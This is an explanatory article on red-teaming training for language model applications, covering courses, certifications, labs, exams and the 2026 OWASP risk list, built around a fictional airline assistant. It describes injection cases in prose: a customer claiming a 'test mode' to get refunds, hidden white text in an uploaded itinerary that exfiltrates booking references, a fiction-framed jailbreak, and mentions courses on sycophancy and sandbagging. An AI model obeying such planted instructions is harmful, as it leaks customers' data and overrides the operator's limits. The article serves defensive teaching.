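# Red-teaming curricula for language model applications

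## What is adversarial testing of a language model application, and what is there to teach?

A large language model is a program that predicts which fragment of text is likely to follow a given passage, and writes whole answers by repeating this step. A language model application is a product built around such a model, such as a customer-service assistant or a tool that summarises email. Red teaming is structured testing in which people or programs act as adversaries and try to make such a system fail, so that its developers can fix faults before somebody exploits them. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance. Its *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) defines the scope of red teaming broadly to include user safety, operator security, the trust of users and partners, and ordinary performance gaps.

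The term "red teaming" comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to a tabletop exercise that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. In the Cold War simulations that the RAND Corporation ran for the US government, red stood for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, the National Security Agency applied the idea to computing, using teams to assess the security of classified systems. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few people in AI without a military or security background knew the term.

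### The parts of an application

A fictional airline, for example, puts an assistant on its website. The assistant uses the airline's help pages to answer questions and reads documents that customers upload, such as a medical certificate or a travel agency's itinerary. It remembers earlier chats with the same customer, looks up bookings, and can issue refunds of up to 200 dollars without asking staff. The customer sees a chat window, but the application behind it has several components.

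| Part | What it does in the airline's assistant |
|---|---|
| Model | Generates replies, and requests to tools, from all the text it receives |
| System prompt | Holds the airline's standing instructions on tone, refund policy and topics to decline, which customers should not see |
| Retrieval | Finds relevant passages in help pages and uploads and adds them to the model's input (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG) |
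| Tools | Look up a booking or pay a refund when the model requests it |
| Memory | Stores notes on past chats and adds them to later ones |
| Filters | Block some messages on their way in or out |
| Interface | Displays the reply and makes its links clickable |

Because the assistant can choose and carry out actions through tools over several steps, it is also an agent, in the usual term.

Before each reply, the software combines the system prompt, the conversation, the retrieved passages, the stored notes and any tool results into a single input, the context window. *Foundations of AI Red Teaming*, the opening module of an online course, identifies the main weakness of these products as the model's processing of everything in the window by the same mechanism, with no inherent way to tell the operator's instructions from the text of a document. Any place where an outsider can get text into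 the window is therefore an entry point. Besides the obvious chat box, a tester at the airline would include the uploads, the stored notes and perhaps the special-requests field of a booking, which a passenger fills in and the look-up tool later returns.

Testing the model alone is therefore not enough to test the application. The bare model has no refund function, so prompting it cannot reveal whether the airline's software enforces the 200-dollar limit in code or only includes it in the system prompt. The fullest account from practice is *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft's red team, which had run more than 80 operations covering over 100 products by October 2024. The paper warns that an attack that works on a model may fail against the finished product, and that a team that looks only at the model will miss faults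 in the databases, filters and cloud services around it.

In one of their cases, a video-processing application used an outdated component, FFmpeg, and a malicious video file could make the server send requests to internal resources that the attacker had no right to reach. The language model played no part in this fault. In another case, the testers went through several components in turn. They used prompts in a language with little training data to expose the application's internal Python functions. They then planted text in material that the application processed, which led it to write a script that called those functions and sent out private user data. A company picked these cases from its own work, so they do not show how often model-only testing misses something serious, but they do show that such faults occur in real products.

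Testing the model is still useful, mostly for showing a team which attacks are worth trying. Larger models can often decode instructions in base64, which represents text as a string of letters and digits, but a small model may not understand them, making the attack pointless. The harm a failure causes also depends on how the model is used. As Bullwinkel and colleagues point out, the same model could help a novelist or summarise patient records, and a failure with patient records is much worse.

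Majumdar and colleagues would widen the test further. They argue that current practice concentrates on flaws in finished models and neglects red teaming's older purpose, which was to challenge a plan before anyone carried it out. For the airline, that would mean asking at the start whether a language model should issue refunds at all. They are arguing for what red teaming should be, and they don't measure what the narrower version misses. Still, the refund question is a good one, and testers would not reach it by writing more attack prompts.

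### How red teaming differs from benchmarks and penetration tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts that testers give to every model, usually with automatic scoring. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK's online safety regulator, gives the example of a trial benchmark from the industry group ML Commons, with more than 43,000 prompts in 13 categories of harm. The airline could use such a benchmark to find out which of two models produces hateful text more often, but the prompts would not cover its refund rules.

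Red teamers write their attacks for one system and change them as the results come in. If a misspelt word slips past a filter, they try more misspellings. Ofcom notes that this makes exercises hard to compare, since each uses different attacks. A vendor's statement that its product "passed red teaming" therefore means little unless the vendor also says what the team tried. Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that benchmarks measure harms that are already defined, while red teaming can find new ones, which may then be added to the next benchmark.

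Ofcom's definition is narrow. It describes people entering prompts into a model to see whether the model produces harmful content. This fits a chatbot with nothing attached to it, but would not cover the airline's uploads, stored notes and refund tool.

The other related practice is penetration testing, in which authorised testers try to break into a network or a piece of software. According to OWASP's *AI Red Teaming*, conventional teams test whether an attacker can gain access, while AI red teams test whether an attacker can get the system to act against its own constraints. The distinction is useful for the airline because every customer already has access to the assistant and could talk it into an undeserved refund without breaking into anything.

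The same OWASP page goes too far when it adds that an AI red teamer "does not run a port scan" (probe a machine for open network services). Microsoft's video-processing case began with a scan of the services that the application used, and OWASP's longer guide keeps the stages of a conventional attack, from reconnaissance to the removal of data, and adds tests of the model's behaviour. Red teaming an application seems to include much of a penetration test and to add attention to content, such as abuse, bias or false information that the system states with confidence.

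Microsoft's team plays ordinary users as well as attackers, because a person with no bad intent can trigger a failure by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues think that harmful output is probably worse when it reaches such a person than when somebody worked to extract it. An airline, for example, would want to know if its application gave an invented baggage allowance to a passenger who asked in good faith.

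### Why the same attack can fail once and then work

Conventional software mostly gives the same output for the same input, so a tester can expect a working exploit to work again. A language model assigns probabilities to many possible next fragments of text, and the software usually picks one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely fragments. One different word near the beginning of a reply can turn a refusal into compliance, because the rest of the reply builds on it. The input may also have changed without the tester noticing. The airline's assistant might retrieve a different help page the second time, or add a note from the first attempt to the input.

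Suppose an attack on the assistant succeeds in 5% of attempts, and each attempt starts a fresh chat, so the attempts are independent. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is then (1 − 0.05)ⁿ. For ten attempts this is about 60%, so a tester who stops at ten will more often than not find nothing. It takes 59 attempts to bring the chance of missing the fault below 5%. An attacker with a simple script can make 100 attempts, which gives a more than 99% chance of at least one success.

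For this reason testers report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in a stated set that count as successful. The person, rule or model that decides whether an attempt counts as successful is usually called the judge. When Microsoft's team probed an image generator for gender bias, it sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand.

OWASP also asks how a tester can tell an attack's effect from the model's ordinary errors if the model behaves correctly somewhat more than 90% of the time. Suppose the airline's assistant grants improper refunds in 1% of honest requests. Three improper refunds in a hundred hostile requests would look like a successful attack, but the ordinary error rate alone would produce three or more in about 8% of batches of that size. The team needs to measure a baseline on honest requests and run more attempts.

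### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

Two kinds of attack, prompt injection and jailbreaks, recur in all this material. Prompt injection is input that makes the model follow instructions its developer did not intend. It is direct when the user types it and indirect when it is in content the model processes, such as a web page or a file. A jailbreak is input that gets a model to produce content its safety training or policy forbids.

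On the airline's assistant the three look quite different:

- **Direct injection.** A customer types that the refund policy no longer applies, that the system is now in test mode, and that the assistant should pay 200 dollars. If the refund goes through, the customer's words have overridden the airline's.
- **Indirect injection.** A dishonest travel agency sends its clients an itinerary with white text on a white background. The text tells the assistant to put the client's booking reference into a link to the agency's site. A client uploads the file in good faith to ask about luggage. The agency never opened the chat, and the client is the victim.
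- **Jailbreak.** A customer claims to be writing a thriller and coaxes out a method for getting a weapon past airport security. The same trick might work on the bare model, with no airline involved.

The name "prompt injection" dates from 2022 and alludes to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. David C argues that the comparison is dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. Developers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the user's text separately from the command so that the database never executes it. A language model has no such separation; it just predicts the next fragment of text. Developers can make attacks less likely to succeed by marking passages as data or training a model to give them less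 weight. But David C thinks it quite likely that nobody will ever eliminate the vulnerability completely, and advises developers to limit what the model can do if an attack succeeds. The airline, for example, could cap refunds in ordinary code.

People disagree about how to use the terms "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking". Willison (2024), the developer who coined "prompt injection", complained that people kept using it for jailbreaking. By his definitions, reproduced in the web note *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, prompt injection requires an application that combines its developer's trusted prompt with someone else's untrusted text, while jailbreaking targets the safety filters built into the model. The founder of the teaching site Learn Prompting has written that he first misunderstood the terms. However, the security vendor Pillar Security points out that OWASP's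 2025 risk list and MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, both classify jailbreaking under prompt injection.

That classification makes some sense, since both attacks work through crafted input, and a hidden instruction in a file can itself contain a jailbreak. But the distinction matters for repairs, because a stricter refund tool does nothing about the thriller writer's request, and a model that refuses every question about weapons may still leak a booking reference.

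### Courses, manuals and risk lists

A course teaches a person, a manual guides a project, and a risk list sets out what to look for. The course *Foundations of AI Red Teaming* assumes basic Python and some security knowledge, runs to about 10,500 words and includes a practical exercise. The skill it describes combines security testing, an understanding of how models learn, and a feel for framing and persona close to a con artist's. A manual covers how to set the scope, which layers to test, what to record and when to test again, but it mostly assumes that someone on the team knows how to attack. The best-known risk list is OWASP's Top 10 for language model applications. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, does a similar job in more academic form, sorting attacks by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. People in the field call both manuals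 and lists "frameworks", which hides a practical difference, since a tester with only a list knows that prompt injection exists but not how many attempts to make.

None of this has to do with "curriculum learning", a technique for training models, automated attackers among them, on tasks of increasing difficulty.

The material is recent. OWASP's risk list began in 2023 as a community effort, and in the same year the DEF CON hacker conference hosted what Majumdar and colleagues call the largest AI red teaming exercise ever. In July 2024 Ofcom still found no industry standard or clear consensus on how to do red teaming. The Japan AI Safety Institute published its *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2024) that September and revised it in March 2025. OWASP updated its risk list in November 2024 and announced its red teaming guide in January 2025, the same month Microsoft's team published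 its lessons.

In December 2025 OWASP published a separate risk list for agents, which CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* describes as a companion to the older list. By 1 July 2026 OWASP had released a fuller Red Teaming Manual with an eight-phase method. NeuralTrust (2026), a vendor that contributed to the manual, reported that it was open for public comment. OWASP (2026) published the latest edition of the main risk list in August. By then training providers were also offering practical exams in which candidates must attack a working system.

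## Which courses and certifications exist, and how are they organised?

Courses that teach newcomers to attack language model applications last from 79 minutes to 100 hours, and prices range from free to well over $1,000. Most of the exams date from 2026.

The providers wrote nearly all the public material on these programmes, and much of it is also sales copy. EC-Council's brochure *Certified Offensive AI Security Professional* (February 2026) advertises "the only credential built for offensive AI security work", but two competitors launched their own exams within two months. Course pages are fairly reliable for hours, prerequisites and numbers of exercises, but they offer little beyond testimonials as evidence that a course makes anyone a better tester.

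### Short courses

The shortest programme is Dora and Martial's *Red Teaming LLM Applications*, offered by DeepLearning.AI, an online teaching platform, and Giskard, which makes AI testing software. It begins with an overview of what goes wrong in chatbots and then moves on to attacking some. Next it automates the attacks with Giskard's open-source library, adds a language model to help, and ends with a full assessment that takes 15 minutes. Learners see each activity once and have little time to practise.

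Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming 101* is a series of ten video episodes. Four cover attacks, one covers defence, and three show how to automate attacks with PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source tool. Like the Giskard course, it teaches its sponsor's software. The ideas carry over to other tools, but a team still choosing a tool has little reason to favour the one its course used.

Antisyphon Training's *Hacking AI-LLM Applications* is a four-hour live workshop that cost 25 dollars in August 2026. The instructors assume no prior knowledge, so four of the six parts cover machine learning, language models, prompt writing and system design before the course turns to threats. Students then attack a copy of Open WebUI, software that adds a chat page, document retrieval and tools to a model. This setup is much closer to the airline's assistant than a chatbot without retrieval or tools would be.

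In October 2026, the security company SpecterOps launched an eight-hour course with OpenAI. It covers building and assessing language model systems, attacking them, and using AI in defensive work such as reverse engineering (Lagonsin, 2026, *SpecterOps & OpenAI launch AI security training course*). Using AI to examine other software is a different skill from testing AI, but providers sell both as "AI security", so a buyer has to read the syllabus to see how much time each gets.

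### Longer courses and certifications

The *AI Red Team Academy* is a free, open-source course of eight modules that takes 60 to 80 hours. Each module has a lab that runs on the learner's own computer through Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run.

Learn Prompting's *AI Red Teaming and AI Security Masterclass + AIRTP+ Certification* takes about 25 hours, including a little over 11 hours of recorded video. Its three projects run on HackAPrompt, a practice platform that grew out of a prompt-hacking competition. Learners write down each prompt they tried, what the model did and what they changed next, then compare their approach with a recorded solution. Note-taking is a good habit to teach early, because without notes a tester can't later say which change made an attack work.

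The training company INE (2026) launched its eAIS certification in June for people who run systems but do not build AI, such as help-desk staff and system administrators. INE places the exam between general AI literacy and advanced red teaming, and much of the syllabus covers safeguards.

The remaining four are for people who already work in security. EC-Council, which also runs the Certified Ethical Hacker exam, teaches its COASP course in five days. In *SEC536*, a three-day SANS Institute course, Nethercott and Douglas teach students to probe a deployed model for faults in its training, such as telling users what they want to hear (sycophancy) or deliberately underperforming in a test (sandbagging). The other syllabuses mostly lack this topic. OffSec (2026) divides its AI-300 course into eleven modules, the last of which is a full attack on a simulated company. The *AI-300* page lists 50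 to 100 hours of content and a starting price of $1,749.

The fourth, *AI Red Teamer*, shows why a title is a poor guide to content. Hack The Box, an online training platform, developed this path with Google. It has twelve modules containing 230 sections. Of these, 12 cover prompt injection, 14 cover the unsafe handling of a model's output, and 14 cover the software around the model, together about 17% of the path. Another 63 sections, or 27%, teach students to alter an input slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. The airline would need that skill if it checked passport photographs by machine, but the skill has little bearing on a chat assistant that pays refunds.

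The table lists programmes roughly from least to most demanding. The entries are based on the providers' own descriptions, except for the SpecterOps row, which is based on a press report.

| Programme | Audience and prerequisites | Time | Order of topics | Exercises | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLearning.AI and Giskard (Dora and Martial) | Beginners; basic Python recommended | 1 h 19 min | Vulnerabilities, red teaming, work at scale, use of a second model, full assessment | 5 code examples | Short graded quiz for paying members |
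| AI Red Teaming 101 (Microsoft) | Security staff, engineers, business leaders; no prerequisites stated | Not stated | Models, direct and indirect injection, single- and multi-turn attacks, defence, automation | Demonstrations and labs | None stated |
| Hacking AI-LLM Applications (Antisyphon Training) | Security staff new to AI; no prior knowledge | 4 h | Machine learning, language models, prompt writing, system design, threats, attacks | Hosted labs | Certificate of completion |
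| SpecterOps and OpenAI (Lagonsin) | Security practitioners; prerequisites not stated | 8 h | System design, attacks, AI in defensive work | Labs | None stated |
| eAIS (INE) | IT support, operations, junior security staff, career changers | Not stated | Foundations, abuse, controls, testing, safe daily use | Hands-on exercises | Exam in five domains; format not stated |
| Masterclass (Learn Prompting) | Security staff, developers, managers; familiarity with chatbots useful | About 25 h | Concepts, attacks, defences, automation and wider attack surfaces | 3 projects | 24-hour window: 40 questions and 2 live challenges |
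| *AI Red Team Academy* | Security and AI staff; basic machine learning, Python, command line, Docker | 60–80 h | Foundations, prompts, retrieval, agents, supply chain, model theft, automation, full engagement | 8 labs | None stated |
| COASP (EC-Council) | Security professionals; 3 years' experience | 5 days | Method, reconnaissance, scanning, prompts, model attacks, training data, agents, infrastructure, hardening, incident response | 30 exercises | 6 hours, 70 questions, some of them practical |
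| SEC536 (Nethercott and Douglas) | Security staff with hands-on experience; web security and HTTP APIs | 3 days, or 18 h self-paced | Model internals, reconnaissance, injection and retrieval, jailbreaks, infrastructure, training faults, agents | 15 labs | Separate hands-on exam, GAIPT |
| AI Red Teamer (Hack The Box) | Security professionals; prerequisites not stated | 230 sections | Machine learning, prompts, outputs, training data, systems, evasion, privacy, defence | Exercises in the modules | Separate 7-day practical exam, COAE |
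| AI-300 (OffSec) | Experienced security staff; some familiarity with AI | 50–100 h | Reconnaissance, agents, retrieval, embeddings, tools, supply chain, infrastructure, threat modelling, full engagement | Labs | 24-hour practical exam (OSAI), then 24 hours to submit the report |

### The order most courses share

No two syllabuses match, but most of the longer ones cover roughly the same subjects: foundations, threat modelling, attacks through prompts, retrieval, agents, infrastructure, automation and reporting. The *AI Red Team Academy* follows this order most closely. Most stages depend on something the learner learned earlier.

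Foundations cover how a model handles its input and why its replies vary. Without them, a learner may see a hidden sentence in an itinerary take over an airline's assistant without knowing why it worked or where else to try it. Threat modelling comes next and means listing what an attacker could want from the system, where they could get in, and which parts of the system trust each other. A learner who doesn't know what reaches the model's input would miss entry points such as the special-requests field of a booking.

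Prompt attacks make a good first practical exercise because the learner types something and sees the result at once. The threat model supplies a goal, such as getting an undeserved refund. In a retrieval attack, the instruction is planted in a document, which the application has to find and select before the wording can have any effect. If the planted instruction fails, a learner who has already seen it work in the chat can suspect the search step, while one who hasn't would have to consider both the wording and the search.

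In the agent stage, learners have to trace an injected instruction further. It may enter through an uploaded file, stay in the assistant's memory and cause a payment two chats later. This stage draws on the material about prompts and retrieval, and also covers what each tool allows the model to do.

The infrastructure part of a course depends least on the earlier parts. Any penetration tester already knows about exposed servers, leaked access keys and tampered software packages, and could take this part first. Courses probably put it late because their students come to learn what is new.

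Automation belongs near the end because reading replies by hand first helps learners write a good scoring rule. In Microsoft's ninth episode, the learner sets up a list of prompts, a target and a rule for scoring the replies, and the program then applies that rule to every reply, even if the rule is flawed. A learner who has read fifty replies by hand knows that the assistant may agree to a refund in words but never call the refund tool. A rule that looks for "your refund is approved" would count that as a success. Reporting comes last because it depends on earlier findings, and several courses combine it with a full exercise against a simulated company.

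OffSec and EC-Council are exceptions. OffSec puts threat modelling tenth of eleven modules, just before the final exercise, and goes straight from reconnaissance to attacking agents, with no separate module on prompt injection. EC-Council teaches automated scanning and fuzzing (sending a program large numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks) before its module on prompts. Both expect students with a security background, who have presumably mapped and scanned a target before. For a team without that background, teaching threat modelling so late looks like a mistake, because the team would spend most of the course choosing targets based on what it had just learned to attack.

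### Developers, penetration testers and everyone else

Developers need an exercise that ends in a repaired product. *Red-Team Your Own LLM API*, a lab of four to five hours, is a good example. The student spends the first 45 minutes building a deliberately weak service, with a fake secret in its system prompt, then breaks it and hardens it. The student also has to prove which defence stopped each attack. This is difficult if a team adds a filter and rewrites the system prompt before retesting, because either change may have stopped the attack. The lab also produces regression tests, which repeat the old attacks automatically when somebody changes the code. These tests may be worth more to the airline's developers than the attacks themselves, since a new system prompt could bring back an old fault.

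This lab's instructions also forbid students from trying the attacks on anyone else's product, because that would be unauthorised testing. Beginners' courses need this rule more than professional ones do, since the target of a prompt attack is often just a public web page with a chat box.

Penetration testers learn to attack systems from the outside. OffSec trains students to find AI systems on a company's network without alerting its defenders, and to stay unnoticed while they manipulate an agent. A developer doesn't need stealth and can look up the architecture. Testers also have to write a report for someone else, who decides what to fix. In *OSCP to OSAI*, a post for holders of its older certificate, OffSec argues that methodical work under pressure and report writing both carry over from conventional testing, although the reports are harder to write because they must explain risk in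 a system whose behaviour is uncertain.

People outside both professions have fewer courses to choose from. INE teaches operations staff to recognise an attack and to apply basic controls, such as giving a tool no more access than it needs or asking a person to approve an action. At the airline, this would suit the supervisor who decides which refunds staff must check. Learn Prompting's masterclass requires little more than familiarity with a chatbot, so it is the closest of these courses to one for the general public. However, Learn Prompting aims it at professionals and lists it at $1,199 before discounts.

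None of the eleven programmes recruits people for what they know about a particular harm. A passenger who travels with a wheelchair would notice at once that the assistant's advice about batteries in the hold was dangerous, while a skilled attacker might see nothing wrong with it. Courses that teach attack techniques to security staff don't provide this knowledge, so a team that wants it has to bring in people who have it.

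### How a practice lab works

Most of the practical teaching takes place in labs, many of which are capture-the-flag (CTF) exercises. The organisers build an application with known weaknesses, set a goal, and hide a flag, which is a piece of text that the learner can obtain only by carrying out the attack. The learner submits the flag to the scoring system, which can award the points without a human marker.

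The OWASP GenAI Security Project runs a capture-the-flag exercise for agents called FinBot. *FinBot Agentic AI Capture The Flag (CTF) Application* describes it as a simulated financial-services application with a series of challenges. The first challenges concern goal manipulation, in which an attacker gets an agent to pursue something other than its assigned task. The project announced in April 2026 that the platform was open, after demonstrations at that year's RSA security conference (*FinBot CTF Is Live*).

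*OWASP FinBot CTF*, an account by OWASP contributor Modalavalasa, lists unsafe tool use, broken authorisation and weak runtime controls among FinBot's weaknesses, in addition to the model's susceptibility to manipulation. A learner who gets the agent to do something improper therefore has to ask why the surrounding software allowed it. *OWASP Agentic Top 10, Seen in Action*, a conference session on FinBot, also covers traces, the step-by-step records of what the agent received and did. An agent can give a reasonable reply while already working towards the attacker's goal, and only the trace shows this.

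The same design would work for the airline. Its security team could copy the assistant, connect the refund tool to a pretend ledger, and set the goal of getting a refund above 200 dollars. The lab should release the flag only when the ledger records a refund above that amount. If the flag were hidden in the system prompt, a learner could win by getting the assistant to recite its instructions, without moving any money.

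Graded levels make the same goal harder step by step. At the first level of the airline's lab, only a sentence in the system prompt would state the limit. At the second, a filter would also block messages that mention test mode or a change of policy. At the third, a separate model would review each refund before it was issued. At the fourth, ordinary code would enforce the limit, so no wording could get a single payment above it. The learner would have to find another way, perhaps by asking for two refunds of 150 dollars. This last level teaches learners when to stop rewriting the prompt, which they can't learn from an easy win.

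Some existing labs strengthen their defences in stages. In the second lab of the *AI Red Team Academy*, students start with an unprotected chatbot, move on to systems with protective filters, and have to bypass a small model trained to detect prompt injection. They also calculate each strategy's attack success rate. OWASP's *Basileak* has six stages with increasing defences, but the vulnerability is in the model itself, a small one that its makers retrained to be easy to manipulate. Students can use it to practise persuasion, but not to work with tools or permissions.

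Labs differ from real work in ways that a course can only partly correct. The Academy's labs run on small models that fit on a laptop, and a student whose base64 attack fails on one could wrongly conclude that encoding is useless against larger models too. More importantly, a learner in a lab knows there is a weakness to find. OffSec's OSAI exam includes two machines that have no intended weakness and are worth no points, so that candidates have to judge when to give up on a target.

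### What an exam can show

A certificate of completion shows that somebody attended a course, but Learn Prompting awards its certification only to people who pass the exam. Certification exams use multiple-choice questions, flags and written reports, often in combination.

Multiple-choice questions can cover a whole syllabus quickly, and the score doesn't depend on who marks them. They can test whether a candidate knows, for example, that indirect injection arrives through documents, but not whether the candidate could write a document that works. EC-Council's exam has 70 questions in six hours, with a pass mark between 70% and 80%. *Certified Offensive AI Security Professional*, a page from the training partner Phoenix TS, divides these into 65 multiple-choice questions and 5 practical ones. If all 70 carry equal weight, a pass takes between 49 and 56 correct answers, so a candidate could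 pass without completing any practical tasks. The published exam details don't give the weights, however, so the practical tasks may count for more.

A flag shows that the candidate broke something, and it is quick to score and hard to dispute. But it records only one success, so a candidate whose prompt rarely works can keep sending it until it does and get the same credit as one whose prompt works every time. A flag also doesn't show that the candidate understood the fault or could explain it to the people who have to fix it. The exam for the SANS course is somewhat similar to flag-based assessment, in that GIAC, the certification body, tests candidates through tasks on working virtual machines. GIAC will sell the exam separately from the course starting on 9 February 2027.

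A report can show both, but it takes much more time. Hack The Box's *Be the human element in AI hacking with HTB COAE* (2026) announced a seven-day exam in a simulated corporate environment. felixbillieres's *HTB COAE Offensive AI Expert Retex*, one of the few outside descriptions, adds that candidates must submit a report of commercial quality, and that the company allows ten days for three of its other exams. Somebody has to read and mark each report, and two examiners may disagree about whether an explanation is good enough.

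OffSec has published the most detail about its exam, which combines flags with a report. Candidates have 24 hours to attack ten machines. They start from two public entry points, and each leads through a chain of three machines to the same domain controller, the server that manages accounts on a company network. Another machine, which has an AI weakness, is outside both chains. OffSec gives 15 points for each machine with an AI weakness, 10 for each with a conventional one and 5 for the domain controller, out of 100. These figures add up only if five machines have AI weaknesses and two have conventional ones. The pass mark is 75, so a candidate who broke only three of the AI machines would fail with 70 points, even after breaking everything else.

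OffSec also encourages candidates to use AI at every stage and warns that those who don't will probably find the exam extremely hard. In its press release for the same certification, OffSec (2026) stresses the "irreplaceable value of human expertise". These positions are compatible because a person still has to direct the tools. Still, for an employer, a pass is evidence of what a person can do with an AI assistant, which may well be how they will work on the job.

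In the written report, candidates must document every command, script and relevant output, with screenshots, and their points depend on the report as well as the flags. The OffSec template asks for an executive summary followed by a walkthrough of each machine. This format suits a network break-in better than a fault in the airline's assistant, where a single attack may involve an upload, a stored note and a refund, all on one machine.

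OffSec also requires that a competent reader be able to repeat each attack by copying and pasting the steps. This is a good test of a report on a conventional exploit, but a prompt that works one time in twenty will probably fail when pasted, even if the candidate described it perfectly. A report on the airline's assistant would also need an attack success rate, which OffSec does not require.

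## Which categories of attack do the curricula cover, and where do the categories come from?

Many courses take their categories from OWASP's Top 10 for language model applications. EC-Council, the *AI Red Team Academy* and Cybrary's *AI for Red Teams* all name the 2025 edition in their outlines. The Cybrary course runs for under two and a half hours and spends ten minutes on threat modelling with that edition and MITRE ATLAS. OWASP published a new edition on 3 August 2026, and eight of the ten entries changed position.

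### The ten entries of the 2026 list

The table draws on Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), and an article SC Media produced in partnership with OWASP. A dash means that none of these sources reports a change of scope.

| 2026 | Entry | Meaning | 2025 | Change of scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Input makes the model follow instructions its developer did not intend | 1 | Adds instructions in images or audio, and ones that persist in memory |
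| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The application reveals private or confidential data to the wrong person | 2 | – |
| 3 | Excessive agency | The application has more functions, permissions or independence than its job needs | 6 | Refers to OWASP's separate list for agents |
| 4 | Supply chain | A model, dataset or software package from outside brings in a fault | 3 | Adds misplaced trust in model files |
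| 5 | Data and model poisoning | An attacker corrupts the training data or the model | 4 | Adds sabotage through fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Users can run up costs without limit, overload the service or copy the model through mass queries | 10 | Centres on requests that are cheap to send and expensive to answer |
| 7 | Misinformation | The model gives a wrong answer that looks credible enough to act on | 9 | Adds wrong answers that set off actions in other systems |
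| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Users can extract system prompts, tool descriptions or policies | 7 | Replaces "system prompt leakage", which was narrower |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Faults in the index behind document search let outsiders plant or infer content | 8 | – |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Other software uses the model's output without checking it | 5 | Adds terminals, and displays that load outside links automatically |

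The ninth entry refers to embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of passages so that software can find others on similar subjects. Unbounded consumption rose four places on the list and excessive agency rose three, although Invicti says excessive agency climbed the most.

Some changes in scope matter more to a tester than the changes in rank. Under the 2025 list, a tester at the airline would have tried to get the assistant to recite its system prompt. Hidden context also includes the description of the refund tool, which might mention a setting that skips staff review. A customer who knew about this setting could ask for it by name. SC Media reports that OWASP advises assuming outsiders can discover all of this material, keeping passwords and access keys out of it, and never relying on it as the only control on what a user may do.

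Unbounded consumption has changed in a similar way. The airline might limit each customer to 20 messages an hour, but one message could still cost far more than an ordinary one if it makes the assistant search every help page and reason at length. Invicti says that counting requests is no longer enough, and that the 2026 entry calls for spending caps and limits on the amount of text the model processes.

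### How OWASP ranked them

Until 2026, a vote among hundreds of practitioners set the order of OWASP's LLM Top 10. In the new edition, the vote counted for 75% and data on real incidents for 25%. According to Invicti, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* describes the sources as public vulnerability databases and a database of harms from AI. The project's leaders kept the weight of the data low so that "one noisy year of data" would not overturn practitioners' judgement.

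The vote and the incident data differed most on misinformation and prompt injection. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident data, and it ended up seventh. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would not have made the top ten on incidents alone.

OWASP can't have reached this order by averaging the two ranks. Prompt injection was first in the vote and eleventh at best in the data, so its weighted average would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure ranked about the same in both, so it would have averaged about 2 and taken first place. OWASP may have used vote totals instead, which would let a large lead in the vote count for more than a single place. An outsider can't recompute the list from the two percentages alone, and nothing in the data shows that the data should count for a quarter.

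### Why the record holds so few prompt injections

OWASP attributes the difference to a "defense effect". Teams work hard to stop prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database, and the count understates the risk. This is a reasonable explanation of how the practitioners and the record could both be right, since the vote reflects how bad things would be without defences and the record counts only the attacks that still get through.

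OWASP's explanation that defences keep the count low is hard to check, because a low count has other possible causes. Attackers may seldom try, or they may succeed without anyone noticing. Vulnerability databases also mostly list flaws in widely installed products, so a trick that works only on one airline's own assistant would probably never appear there. To separate these explanations, OWASP would need to know how many attempts the defences block, or how often prompt injection succeeds at companies that spend little on defence. If OWASP is right, those companies should have many incidents, but they are also the least likely to keep the logs that would reveal them. The evidence does not establish Invicti's conclusion that low counts mean the defences are working.

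One could use the same argument to explain away a low count for any risk that people spend money on. OWASP used it to explain the low count for prompt injection but moved misinformation up because of its high count, although reporting habits may have affected both counts. Anyone can notice a false answer and post a picture of it, but the victim of a hidden instruction that sends out a booking reference may see no sign of it.

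The voters' jobs may also have affected the order, since people who work on a threat every day might rank it higher than its victims would. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems*, notes that Steve Wilson, who led the project with Rock Lambros, is also chief AI officer at the security company Exabeam. OWASP (2026) announced four new sponsors alongside the list, including F5 and WitnessAI, and WitnessAI's chief executive used the occasion to call for more controls on agents. None of this shows that the order is wrong.

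For the airline, the dispute affects how to divide limited testing days more than what to test. The team should test prompt injection whatever its rank, because it is an obvious way to reach the refund tool. Misinformation probably deserves more time than its seventh place suggests, because the application can misstate a baggage allowance without an attacker, and such failures have at least been recorded.

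### Three other ways to sort attacks

OWASP's main list treats the model as one component of an application. Once the model can call tools, carry memory between sessions and trigger further events, the project's leaders refer readers to a second list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. The airline's assistant does all of these things, so its testers need both lists.

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced the second list, with entries coded ASI01 to ASI10. In agent goal hijack (ASI01), an attacker changes what the agent is trying to do, and in tool misuse (ASI02), the agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way. The next three are identity and privilege abuse, supply chain faults, and unexpected code execution. ASI06 is memory or context poisoning, which can change an agent's behaviour long after the first contact.

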